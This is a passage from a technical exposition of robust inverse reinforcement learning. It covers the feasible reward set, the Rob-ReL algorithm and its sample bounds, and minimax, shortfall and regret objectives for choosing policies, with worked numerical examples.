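This is the expert's shortfall, which the suboptimality tolerance limits to $t$. It equals the smallest duality gap in the linear program. Under the constraint $r_1\ge r_2$, the rewards $(0.50,0.51,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ are both infeasible, but their scores are 0.01 and 1.

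The score is also easier to estimate than the set, because for a given reward it involves only two returns, and small errors in the dynamics change both only slightly. The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment before it receives any reward. It then estimates the score of any reward the analyst supplies and classifies the reward by comparing the score with a threshold. In linear problems, the amount of data the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of states.

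The analyst gives up some precision about the set. A reward with a score of 0.01 may be far from every reward with a score of zero if the expert's behaviour barely depends on the difference. This can matter for the minimax rule in a new environment where the difference has large effects. The analyst can still keep the target in the set by setting the threshold slightly above the declared tolerance to allow for the estimation error.

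### From a set to a choice

Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set does not determine which reward or policy to choose. More data of the same kind reduce only the $4H\epsilon$ term in the bound $\mathcal I+4H\epsilon$, so the half-point loss in the rewired building remains.

The linear program has the same limitation, since a solver given no objective may return the constant reward. RLP's planning guarantee ensures only that a reward built from some pair $(V,G)$ is nearly as good as the feasible reward with the same pair, and the analyst doesn't know which pair belongs to the target.

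Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how accuracy in the Hausdorff distance carries over to a single reward selected by a rule such as maximum margin or maximum entropy. It carries over easily to worst-case regret, as the bound shows, because the maximum over a set changes little when the set changes little. The point where an optimum occurs can be less stable. If a selection rule maximises a linear function that is nearly constant on one face of the set, a slight tilt of that face can move the selected reward from one corner of it to another.

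The minimax rule is also hard to compute, because it requires finding the feasible reward that is worst for a given choice. IRLO, PIRLO and CATY-IRL can all check a reward that the analyst proposes, but checking proposals one at a time is a poor way to find the worst one. These checks are more useful for auditing the output of other methods. PIRLO, for instance, can classify a proposed reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and Lazzati and colleagues tried this with interpretable rewards on highway driving data.

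## Rob-ReL, an algorithm with sample and computing guarantees

Finding the worst feasible reward is much easier when the task is to produce a single number than when it is to produce a policy. Lazzati and Metelli designed Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning) for one such numerical task, predicting how much better one policy is than another under the target reward. The algorithm also reports how wrong its prediction could be.

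### The prediction problem

Suppose an analyst has two policies, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and wants to know the difference between their returns,

$$\Delta(r)=J^{\pi^1}(r)-J^{\pi^2}(r)=\langle d^{\pi^1}-d^{\pi^2},\,r\rangle ,$$

when $r$ is the target reward $r^\star$. A taxi company might have two automatic driving policies, for example, and want to know how much more a customer would value the first. If the first policy costs more to run, the company needs the size of the difference as well as its sign. A prediction $x$ has a loss of $\lvert x-\Delta(r^\star)\rvert$.

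The evidence can be any mixture of three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Constraint on the reward |
|---|---|
| A demonstrator $\pi^D$ with tolerance $t$ | $J^*(r)-J^{\pi^D}(r)\le t$ |
| One trajectory is no better than another | the first trajectory's return is at most the second's |
| One policy is no better than another | the first policy's return is at most the second's |

Each piece of feedback may come from a different environment, with its own dynamics and starting state, as long as all environments have the same states, actions and number of steps. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

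The two kinds of comparison are linear in the reward, and a demonstrator's shortfall is a maximum of linear functions, so the feasible set is convex. A lower limit on the shortfall would not preserve convexity. If the expert in the three-action task plays the first action and loses at least 0.6 as a result, the rewards $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are both feasible, but their midpoint $(0,0.5,0.5)$ is not. Lazzati and Metelli mention two other kinds of feedback that do preserve convexity: knowing that a demonstrator is close to the worst possible, and knowing that one policy earns at least a given fraction of another's return.

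### Why the midpoint is the robust prediction

Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest values of $\Delta(r)$ over the feasible set. For any prediction $x$, the worst reward is one that puts the true difference at one end of this range, so

$$\max_{r\ \text{feasible}}\lvert x-\Delta(r)\rvert=\max\{x-m,\ M-x\}.$$

The two terms on the right add up to $M-m$ whatever $x$ is. The larger one is therefore at least $(M-m)/2$, and it equals $(M-m)/2$ only when the two are equal. This happens at

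$$x=\frac{M+m}{2},\qquad\text{with worst error}\qquad \mathcal I=\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

The minimax problem thus reduces to two ordinary optimisation problems, one for each end of the range. Convexity of the feasible set makes $m$ and $M$ easier to find, but the proof does not require it.

In the three-action task, suppose the expert always plays the first action and has a tolerance of 0.1. The analyst wants to know how much better the first action is than the second, so $\Delta(r)=r_1-r_2$. The first action can be worse by at most 0.1 and better by at most 1, which gives $m=-0.1$ and $M=1$. The robust prediction is 0.45, and its worst error is 0.55.

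The same two numbers are enough to check any other prediction. A method that returned the constant reward would predict a difference of zero, which could be wrong by as much as 1.

### From recorded behaviour to estimated constraints

Rob-ReL first estimates how the policies behave. Given $n$ recorded trajectories of a policy, it sets $\hat d_h(s,a)$ to the fraction of them in which the policy was in state $s$ and took action $a$ at step $h$. It does this for $\pi^1$, $\pi^2$, every demonstrator and every policy in a comparison. When the feedback compares two single trajectories, the analyst already has both, so no estimate is needed.

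Rob-ReL can use these counts to estimate a policy's return under any reward, without a model of the dynamics. It therefore doesn't have to explore the target environment or the environments where people compared policies. It does need recordings of $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ in the target environment, so someone has to run both policies there first. If that is too dangerous, the analyst has to estimate the target dynamics and compute the occupancy measures from them.

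Demonstrations are harder to use because the constraint contains $J^*(r)$, the highest return any policy can achieve. Recordings of the demonstrator do not show how well untried behaviour would have done. The optimisation also needs $J^*(r)$ for many rewards that the analyst cannot list in advance, so the same exploration has to work for all of them.

This is the problem of reward-free exploration. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) explores to reduce the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. Rob-ReL uses a related algorithm, RF-Express, from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020). RF-Express keeps an upper bound on the estimation error and stops once the bound is small enough. It gives rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tries, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt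 n$.

To estimate $J^*(r)$ to within $\eta$ for every reward, RF-Express needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\eta^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound that *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* cites for comparison is of order $H^2S^2A/\eta^2$, so when there are many states, the two differ by one factor of $H$. Rob-ReL runs RF-Express once in each demonstrator's environment.

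### Finding the two ends of the range

Rob-ReL minimises and then maximises the estimated $\Delta(r)$ over the estimated feasible set. It uses the primal-dual subgradient method of Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), which replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it. The standard approach would be to take a small step that improves the objective and then move to the nearest feasible reward, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that finding this reward is itself a non-trivial problem.

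Write each constraint as $g_i(r)\le 0$ and give it a price $\lambda_i\ge 0$. For the lower end of the range, the method works with the Lagrangian

$$L(r,\lambda)=\Delta(r)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(r),$$

and alternates between two updates with step size $\alpha$:

$$r\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(r-\alpha\,\partial_rL\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\text{project}\big(\lambda+\alpha\,g(r)\big).$$

The first update lowers the Lagrangian and clips every reward to the range from 0 to 1. The second raises the Lagrange multipliers of violated constraints and lowers those of constraints that hold with slack, while keeping all multipliers non-negative and their Euclidean norm below a limit $s$. For the upper end, the method reverses the signs.

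The shortfall has kinks where the optimal policy changes, so it does not have a gradient everywhere. A subgradient is a slope that plays the same role at a kink. For a demonstrator it is

$$d^{\pi^*_r}-d^{\pi^D},$$

where $\pi^*_r$ is any policy that is optimal under the current reward. Backward induction, which works out the best action from the last step to the first, finds such a policy exactly in the estimated environment. The resulting update lowers the reward where the optimal policy goes and raises it where the demonstrator went, in proportion to the price.

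In the three-action example with a tolerance of 0.1, the method minimises $r_1-r_2$ by lowering $r_1$ and raising $r_2$. Once $r_2$ is more than 0.1 above $r_1$, the expert's shortfall exceeds the tolerance and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier increases. The constraint term works against these changes to the rewards, and it cancels the effect of the objective when the multiplier is 1. The method can overshoot this point and circle around it, so Rob-ReL averages the rewards from all iterations and evaluates $\Delta$ at the average.

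The final Lagrange multiplier also measures how sensitive the end of the range is to a change in the constraint. In this example the lower end is $m=-t$, so raising the tolerance $t$ by 0.01 lowers $m$ by 0.01, and the multiplier is the ratio of the two changes, 1. If a constraint had a multiplier of 100, an error of 0.001 in that constraint could shift the end of the range by about 0.1.

The linear program for the feasible set can also be solved directly, without these iterations. With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and one demonstrator, it has 180 unknown rewards and 60 unknown values, which is small for standard software. Solving it directly requires no step size or limit on the Lagrange multipliers. Both methods would need the same amount of data to estimate the constraints.

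### The first version returned a reward

In the first version of the paper, Lazzati and Metelli presented three algorithms that share these estimation and optimisation steps. TRACTOR-ReL returns a reward, INFO-ReL returns the radius and diameter of the feasible set, and CATY-ReL returns the worst-case error of any reward the analyst supplies. In that version, they assumed $\pi^1$, $\pi^2$ and the target dynamics were known.

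Let $r_m$ and $r_M$ be feasible rewards that attain the two ends of the range, $m$ and $M$. TRACTOR-ReL returns an estimate of their average, $(r_M+r_m)/2$. This average is feasible because the feasible set is convex. The return difference is linear in the reward, so under the average reward it equals $(M+m)/2$, the robust prediction. Given enough data and iterations, the worst-case error of TRACTOR-ReL's reward is, with high probability, within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

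Rob-ReL doesn't select a reward, because the analyst wants only the return difference. Skipping this step saves almost no computation, since both methods have to find the two ends of the range. A reward is still useful when there are very many policies to evaluate or when nobody has specified the policies yet.

However, a reward chosen to compare one pair of policies can be poor at comparing another. In the three-action example, $(1,0,1)$ attains $M$ and $(0.9,1,1)$ attains $m$. Their average, $(0.95,0.5,1)$, correctly gives 0.45 for the first action minus the second. It also gives $-0.5$ for the second action minus the third, although the demonstrations don't show which of those is better. The true difference could be anything from $-1$ to $1$, so this prediction could be off by as much as 1.5, while a prediction of zero could be off by at most 1.

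### The guarantee and where its factors come from

The theorem for Rob-ReL relies on Slater's condition, which requires some reward $\bar r$ to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. The amount of room is the Slater margin $\xi>0$:

$$g_i(\bar r)\le-\xi\qquad\text{for every constraint } i .$$

Let $\hat x$ be Rob-ReL's prediction and $\hat{\mathcal I}$ its reported worst-case error. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

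$$\lvert\hat x-\Delta(r^\star)\rvert\le\mathcal I+\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lvert\hat{\mathcal I}-\mathcal I\rvert\le\epsilon .$$

The analyst sees $\hat{\mathcal I}$ but not $\mathcal I$, so the usable bound on the prediction error is $\hat{\mathcal I}+2\epsilon$. The guarantee requires at most the following amounts of data, up to constants and further logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\xi^2}\log\frac1\delta\ \text{ trajectories per recorded policy},\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\xi^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{ exploration episodes per demonstrator}.$$

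The Slater margin enters because it limits the prices. Let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal prices for the lower end of the range. At these prices, no reward makes the Lagrangian smaller than $m$, so

$$m\ \le\ L(\bar r,\lambda^*)\ \le\ \Delta(\bar r)-\xi\sum_i\lambda^*_i .$$

Both $m$ and $\Delta(\bar r)$ lie between $-H$ and $H$, so the Lagrange multipliers sum to at most $2H/\xi$. If the error in every estimated constraint is at most $\eta$, with $\eta < \xi/2$, the estimated problem keeps a margin of at least $\xi/2$, so its multipliers sum to at most $4H/\xi$.

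An error of $\eta$ in the objective and in every constraint then shifts each end of the range by at most

$$\eta\Big(1+\frac{4H}{\xi}\Big)\ \le\ \frac{5H\eta}{\xi}.$$

To keep this shift below $\epsilon/2$, the analyst needs $\eta=\xi\epsilon/(10H)$. The number of samples grows as $1/\eta^2$, so the bound includes the factors $H^2$, $1/\xi^2$ and $1/\epsilon^2$.

The remaining factor, $SAH^3$, comes from estimating a policy's return under every reward at once. A return can be as large as $H$, so even for a single reward the number of samples grows as $H^2$. A reward function has $SAH$ coordinates, and the estimate has to be accurate for the worst-case combination of them. Exploration requires a further factor of about $S$ because RF-Express has to learn whole next-state distributions.

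A thin margin can cause real trouble. Suppose one policy plays three actions with probabilities 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, another plays them with probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and a person says the first is at least as good. Their returns differ by $0.01(r_1-r_2)$, so the comparison implies that $r_1\ge r_2$, and the margin is 0.01. Now suppose the recordings of the first policy give frequencies of 0.410, 0.388 and 0.202. The estimated constraint becomes

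$$0.010\,r_1-0.012\,r_2+0.002\,r_3\ \ge\ 0,$$

and the smallest feasible value of $r_1-r_2$ falls from 0 to $-0.167$. Errors of 0.002 in two frequencies have shifted the end of the range by more than 80 times as much.

More feedback never increases the uninformativeness, but it can reduce the Slater margin, because a single reward must then satisfy an additional constraint with slack. The feedback that narrows the range most may therefore also require the most data to use safely.

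### The bound for a small problem

Take a problem with 12 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, which are the dimensions of Lazzati and Metelli's own experiment. Let the accuracy and the Slater margin both be 0.1, the confidence 95%, and the number of constraints six. The theorem and its proof then give these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy required for each constraint, $\xi\epsilon/(10H)$ | 0.0002 |
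| Trajectories per recorded policy, $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$ | about $1.1\times10^9$ |
| Exploration episodes per demonstrator | about $1.7\times10^{10}$ |
| Limit on the norm of the prices, $s$ | 400 |
| Step size, $\alpha$ | about $1.3\times10^{-9}$ |
| Iterations for each end of the range | about $10^{16}$ |

The two data requirements omit constants and most logarithms, which would make them larger. The iteration count includes the constants from the proof. At a million iterations a second, computing each end of the range would take about three centuries.

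The step size comes from the formula

$$\alpha=\frac{\epsilon}{16H\big(1+s\sqrt{6}\big)^2},\qquad s=\frac{4H}{\xi}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{4H}{\xi}\Big)^2+\frac{SAH}{4}} ,$$

where the 6 is the number of constraints. High prices can make the subgradients very large, so the proof has to use tiny steps. When the margin is small, the bound on the number of iterations grows as $1/\xi^4$, so halving the margin multiplies the bound by about 16. It also grows in proportion to the number of constraints, whereas the data requirement per policy grows only logarithmically.

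Lazzati and Metelli call Rob-ReL computationally and sample efficient because all these bounds are polynomial in the size of the problem. This rules out exponential growth, which is a risk when the constraints involve exponentially many policies. But the bounds are far too large for planning a study, even for a toy problem.

Much of the excess comes from assuming the largest possible Lagrange multipliers. In the three-action example with a tolerance of 0.1, the multiplier is 1, although the theoretical bound is 20. If the multipliers in the larger problem never summed to more than 1, an accuracy of 0.025 for each constraint would be enough. That is 125 times coarser than 0.0002, so it would reduce the data requirement by a factor of about 16,000.

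### Experts declared exactly optimal

Slater's condition excludes the simplest behaviour model. For a demonstrator with tolerance $t$, it requires

$$J^*(\bar r)-J^{\pi^D}(\bar r)-t\ \le\ -\xi .$$

The expert's shortfall $J^*(\bar r)-J^{\pi^D}(\bar r)$ cannot be negative, so the theorem requires a tolerance of at least $\xi$. Rob-ReL's definition allows a tolerance of zero, but the theorem does not apply in that case. The theorem also cannot cover a statement that two policies are exactly equally good, because this amounts to two opposite inequalities and no reward satisfies both with a margin of $\xi$.

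The restriction is more than a technicality of the proof. Consider a corridor with a single door that leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. The demonstrator has only one possible action, so every reward is feasible. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for the two rooms. Suppose that 51% of the recorded demonstrations happen to end in room X, while exploration gives the correct figure of 50%. With a tolerance of zero, the estimated constraint is

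$$0.50x+0.50y\ \le\ 0.51x+0.49y ,$$

which simplifies to $x\ge y$. A sampling accident has eliminated half of all rewards, and it would have done so even if the recorded share had been 50.001%.

Suppose the analyst uses this set to predict how much better a policy that goes straight to room X is than one that goes straight to room Y. The true range of $x-y$ is $-1$ to $1$, but the estimated range is 0 to 1. The analyst would predict 0.5 and report a worst-case error of 0.5, but the actual error could be 1.5. A tolerance of 0.01 fixes this case because the constraint becomes $0.01(y-x)\le 0.01$, which every reward satisfies.

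An analyst who believes the expert is optimal can therefore declare a small positive tolerance. The margin cannot exceed the tolerance, so a small tolerance requires a lot of data. If demonstrations are the only feedback, the margin equals the smallest tolerance, because every expert is optimal under a constant reward. Lowering that tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 then requires 100 times as much data. Raising the tolerance reduces the data required but enlarges the feasible set, which can widen the range.

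With a simulator and an exactly optimal expert, one can instead use US-IRL, the uniform sampling algorithm of Metelli and colleagues, which does not need a Slater margin. If it learns the feasible set to within $\epsilon/(2H)$, each end of the range moves by at most $\epsilon$. This takes about $H^5SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ samples, which is Rob-ReL's exploration bound without the factor $1/\xi^2$. But the analyst has to assume that the expert acts optimally in every state and plays each of its actions with some minimum frequency.

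### The road experiment

Lazzati and Metelli tried Rob-ReL on a simulated road with three lanes. Each stretch of a lane contains a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, which gives 12 states. At each of five steps, the agent can try to move left, stay in its lane or move right. An attempt to go left works 60% of the time and an attempt to go right 70% of the time, unless the agent is already at the edge.

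A simulated person, Alice, values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The task is to predict how much more Alice values the policy that always tries to go right than the one that always tries to go left. The true difference is 0.39.

Rob-ReL received six pieces of feedback, generated at random but consistent with Alice's reward: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The demonstrator had a tolerance of 1, a fifth of the largest return that any reward allows. Most of the comparisons included an offset, such as 0.3 or $-0.5$, so the inequality does not simply state which option is better.

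After 1,200 iterations with a step size of 0.01, the results were:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest feasible difference, $m$ | $-0.62$ |
| Largest feasible difference, $M$ | 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's prediction | 0.20 |
| True difference | 0.39 |
| Rob-ReL's actual error | 0.19 |
| Rob-ReL's worst-case error | 0.82 |
| Worst-case error of an arbitrary feasible reward | 1.64 |

The prediction is well within its bound. The midpoint formula halves the worst-case error in any problem, so the drop from 1.64 to 0.82 is not an empirical finding. An error of 1.64 would occur only if a method picked a reward at one end of the range and the target were at the other. With Alice's actual reward as the target, no feasible reward has an error above 1.01. The experiment did not include maximum margin, maximum entropy or any other existing method, so it does not show how far the rewards they select would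 have been from the truth.

The range from $-0.62$ to 1.02 contains zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. The positive prediction favors the first policy, but choosing it could lose up to 0.62 relative to the second, while choosing the second could lose up to 1.02 relative to the first. To establish the preference, the analyst would need feedback that puts the whole range on one side of zero, or equivalently makes the worst-case error smaller than the size of the prediction.

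The sign is also uncertain because the first version of the paper subtracts the returns in the opposite order but gives the same figures for the same two policies. This doesn't affect the width of the range.

In the first version, Lazzati and Metelli also report that TRACTOR-ReL found a reward of 0.62 for balls, 0.48 for squares and 0.02 for triangles. This reward gives the correct return difference, 0.20, but it values squares far above triangles, while Alice prefers triangles. It could therefore mislead an analyst who used it to compare policies that mostly encounter those two items.

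The computation took a few seconds on a laptop. As a check, Lazzati and Metelli divided the feasible set into a fine grid, searched it for the two ends of the range, and got similar results. The grid search was possible because the reward consisted of only three numbers, one per item, whereas the theorem allows a separate reward for each of the 180 combinations of state, action and step.

The step size was also nearly eight million times what the theorem prescribes for an accuracy and margin of 0.1. With the prescribed step, 1,200 iterations would have moved the reward by at most about 0.00001. The optimiser can therefore work well with settings the theorem does not cover, at least in a problem this small. The sample bound remains untested, because Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics.

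## Choosing a policy against the worst reward

Rob-ReL compares two policies that already exist. An analyst who has to deploy a policy must choose one from all possible policies, and must first decide what counts as doing badly. Many robust methods solve a problem of the form

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F}\ \big\{b(r)-J^\pi(r)\big\},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the feasible set and the benchmark $b(r)$ is the return that the policy ought to reach if $r$ is the target. With a benchmark of zero, the rule maximises the worst-case return. With $b(r)=J^{\pi^E}(r)$ it minimises the worst shortfall from the expert, and with $b(r)=J^*(r)$ it minimises the worst regret. The benchmark affects both which policy is best and how hard it is to find.

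### Three answers to one problem

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. If the expert's suboptimality tolerance is 25, both rewards are feasible, because the expert is optimal under the first and 20 short of the best under the second.

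A policy that takes the top route with probability $q$ earns $90+10q$ under the first reward and $90-20q$ under the second. Three values of $q$ compare as follows:

| Policy | Worst return | Worst shortfall from the expert | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route always | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Top route one third of the time | 83.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bottom route always | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Each objective selects a different policy. The worst-case return selects the bottom route, and the shortfall selects copying the expert. The worst-case regret is smallest at $q=\tfrac13$, where the regret under the first reward, $10(1-q)$, equals the regret under the second, $20q$.

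Huang and colleagues' rule selects the bottom route because it guarantees a return of 90. But the worst-case return can change when a constant is added to one of the rewards, and demonstrations often don't determine that constant. For example, if both routes earn 30 more points under the second reward, the top route guarantees 100 and the bottom route still guarantees 90, so the rule switches to copying the expert. In a task of fixed length, this addition changes nobody's preferences and no demonstration could reveal it. The other two objectives subtract one return from another under the same reward, so the added constant cancels.

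Regret has a different weakness. It can depend on options nobody would use. Suppose the original example also has a tunnel that earns 0 under the first reward and 95 under the second. The expert now falls 25 short of the best return under the second reward, which the tolerance still allows. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret never uses the tunnel, but it takes the top route only one sixth of the time instead of one third, because the tunnel raises the best return under the second reward. The worst-case return of the two original routes doesn't change.

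In the environment of the demonstrations, the expert's return is within the tolerance of the best return, so regret exceeds the shortfall by at most the tolerance. The two objectives therefore nearly agree when the expert is good. They can differ more when the expert is poor, or when the agent will act in an environment the expert has never been in.

### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which matches the expert's feature totals, controls the shortfall. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the margin falls below $\epsilon$, some mixture of the listed policies has feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. With $k$ features, this takes a number of rounds of order

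$$\frac{k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{k}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)} .$$

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this into an explicit game between a learner who picks a policy and an adversary who picks the weights:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w}\ w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^E)\big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

Restricting the weights to be non-negative assumes the analyst knows that more of each feature is better, but not how much better. The learner can always get zero by copying the expert. If some policy has higher totals than the expert on every feature, the value of the game is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the weights are. This can't happen when the weights can be any vector of length at most one, as in Abbeel and Ng's setting. The minimum is then the negative of the distance between the two vectors of totals,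 so the learner can do no better than match the expert.

The same limit applies to any set of rewards that contains one under which the expert is optimal. No policy beats the expert under that reward, so no policy can have a worst-case shortfall below zero, and copying the expert achieves zero. Syed and Schapire's learner can improve on the expert only if the expert is suboptimal under every weight vector in the class.

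Their algorithm solves the game with multiplicative weights. It starts with equal weights on all features and computes an optimal policy for those weights. It then lowers the weights of features on which that policy does well relative to the expert, so that the other features count for more in computing the next policy. After many rounds, the learner picks one of the policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds is of order $\log k/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2$. Going from 10 features to 1,000 therefore triples the number of rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows by a factor of more than 100.

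The analyst also needs fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng require a small Euclidean error in the vector of totals, so each total has to be accurate to about $\epsilon/\sqrt k$, and this puts a factor of $k$ into their sample bound. When the weights sum to one, an error of $\epsilon$ in each total is good enough. For features between $-1$ and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

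demonstrations achieve this with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 features, $\epsilon(1-\gamma)=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,700 demonstrations, compared with about 166,000 from Abbeel and Ng's. Some of the saving comes from allowing smaller rewards, because a vector of 100 weights with Euclidean length one can have weights that sum to 10.

### Maximising the worst return over the feasible set

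In Syed and Schapire's game, the adversary's set has only $k$ corners, one for each feature, so the algorithm can keep a number for each corner. A feasible set derived from an expert's behaviour may have exponentially many corners, but Huang and colleagues maximise the worst-case return over such a set without listing its corners.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, with each weight between $-1$ and 1. The feasibility test for a weight vector solves the planning problem under those weights. If the optimal policy beats the expert by more than the tolerance, the weights are infeasible, and comparing that policy with the expert gives an inequality that these weights violate and all feasible weights satisfy. A routine that either accepts a point or returns such an inequality is called a separation oracle. The ellipsoid method can optimise a linear function over a convex set using only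 this oracle. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution, queries the oracle at the centre, and discards the side that the inequality excludes.

The agent's side also needs an oracle to test whether any policy can achieve a proposed vector of feature totals. Huang and colleagues build this oracle from the same planner, using a classical theorem that optimising over a convex set and separating points from it are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. The ellipsoid method then finds the best feature totals exactly in polynomial time, and a mixture of the policies that the planner produced during the search achieves them.

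This is slow in practice, because one ellipsoid method runs inside another. Their second algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, plays the game repeatedly. In each round the agent uses the policy that would do best against the sum of the adversary's past weights plus some random noise. The adversary picks the feasible weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past feature totals, again with noise. After $T$ rounds, a random choice among the agent's policies has a worst-case return within

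$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\log(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best possible, with probability at least $1-2\xi$. The proof assumes that a policy's feature totals sum to at most $k$, so in a discounted task one should first multiply them by $1-\gamma$.

For a small problem with a known model, one linear program does the whole job. Write the feasible set as $\{r: Ar\le c\}$. By duality, the worst return of a policy with occupancy measure $d$ is

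$$\min_{Ar\le c}\langle d,r\rangle=\max_{y\ge 0}\big\{-c\cdot y\ :\ A^\top y=-d\big\}.$$

The outer problem is also a maximisation, so a single program can optimise $d$ and $y$ together. Subtracting the expert's occupancy measure from $d$ gives the corresponding program for the shortfall. The extra value variables in the linear description of the feasible set cause no difficulty.

### Unknown terrain and question blocks

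Huang and colleagues tested the perturbed-leader method on grids with several types of terrain. The expert acted optimally on a 10×10 grid with four types, each with a reward between $-0.5$ and 0, and a goal with a reward of 10. The agent then had to cross a 50×50 grid that also contained a fifth type. After 5,000 rounds, they averaged the policies from the last 2,500. Over 100 runs, the resulting policy never entered the fifth terrain, and it used the other four in roughly the expert's proportions. A baseline agent that guessed the fifth terrain's reward at random often crossed that terrain. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the robust agent stayed farther from the fifth terrain but sometimes slipped into it.

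The theoretical error bound is too loose to be very informative for these runs. With five features, 5,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the bound is 4.8, while rescaled returns from the terrain span only 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 12 million rounds. In practice, the method appeared to converge much sooner. On a 50×50 grid with 25 features, it took 325 rounds and about 55 minutes on a desktop computer, using a faster cutting-plane method in place of the ellipsoid method.

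A second test used CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone on the left and a yellow zone on the right, each with an unknown reward. One expert had trained with only the blue zone, which subtracted 2 points per step, and another with only the yellow zone, which added 2 points per step. The robust agent stayed in a narrow range between the zones when given only the first expert, but ranged further right, into the yellow zone, when given both. The planner was approximate, so the experiment is some evidence that the method tolerates planning errors.

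The agent avoids the unknown terrain because its objective assumes the worst reward. No demonstration constrains the fifth weight, so it can be $-1$, and the agent plans as if it were. Minimising the worst regret would give a different policy. Suppose the agent can cross one unknown square, worth anything from $-1$ to 1, or take a detour with a reward of $-0.3$. The detour has the better worst-case return. But its regret is 1.3 if the square is worth 1, while the regret of crossing is at most 0.7. The policy with the smallest worst regret crosses with probability 0.65.

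This is a reason to prefer the worst-case return when entering unknown terrain could cause real harm and missing an opportunity is tolerable. The experiments can't show whether that preference is right, because their only baseline was an agent that guessed.

### Why regret is harder

The outer problem is no harder for regret than for the other objectives. For a fixed reward, regret is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, so the worst regret is convex in that measure. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, uses this convexity to minimise the worst regret by subgradient steps. He also proves that restricting the search to policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state does not raise the minimum worst regret.

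*PAGAR* (2023) applies the same objective to imitation learning and trains a protagonist policy to reduce its regret against an antagonist policy. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects the objective to success at a task, defined as a return above some threshold. A policy succeeds under every reward in the set if its worst regret is smaller than the gap between the best return and the threshold for each reward.

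The difficulty is in finding the worst reward for a given policy. For the worst-case return, the analyst minimises a linear function over a convex set, which is a linear program. For regret, the analyst has to maximise

$$J^*(r)-J^\pi(r)=\max_{\pi'}\ \langle d^{\pi'}-d^\pi,\,r\rangle,$$

which is convex in $r$. A convex function is easy to minimise but can have many separate peaks.

In the two-route example, suppose the reward puts weight $1-t$ on the first candidate and $t$ on the second. The top route then earns $100-30t$ and the bottom route earns 90, so the regret of always taking the top route is $\max(0,\,30t-10)$. This is zero up to $t=\tfrac13$ and then rises to 20 at $t=1$. A search that starts at $t=0.2$ and moves only when regret increases will stay there and return a worst regret of zero instead of 20.

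The largest value always occurs at a corner of the set, but there may be too many corners to check. In a task with 12 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, the cube of possible rewards has $2^{180}$ corners, about $10^{54}$, before the demonstrations rule out any rewards.

The usual way to plan, working backwards one step at a time, doesn't help either. Regan and Boutilier (2009) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that it would let the adversary choose a new reward at each stage. That would make the adversary too strong, because a single reward function has to apply throughout.

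### What the hardness theorem covers

Xu and Shie Mannor considered a given policy and the set of all rewards that satisfy $n$ linear inequalities. They proved that deciding whether the policy's worst regret over this set is at least 1 is NP-complete in the number of states, actions and inequalities.

The proof encodes a standard hard problem, deciding whether a system of inequalities $Hx\le u$ has a solution in which every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The given policy takes an action that always gives a reward of $-1$. The alternative leads through $n$ states, and in state $i$ the agent chooses between a reward of $-x_i$ and a reward of $-(1-x_i)$, where $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that knows the rewards can get 0 in state $i$ if $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, but gets a negative reward at any value in between. The given policy's regret therefore reaches 1 only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, which the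 set of rewards allows only if the system has such a solution.

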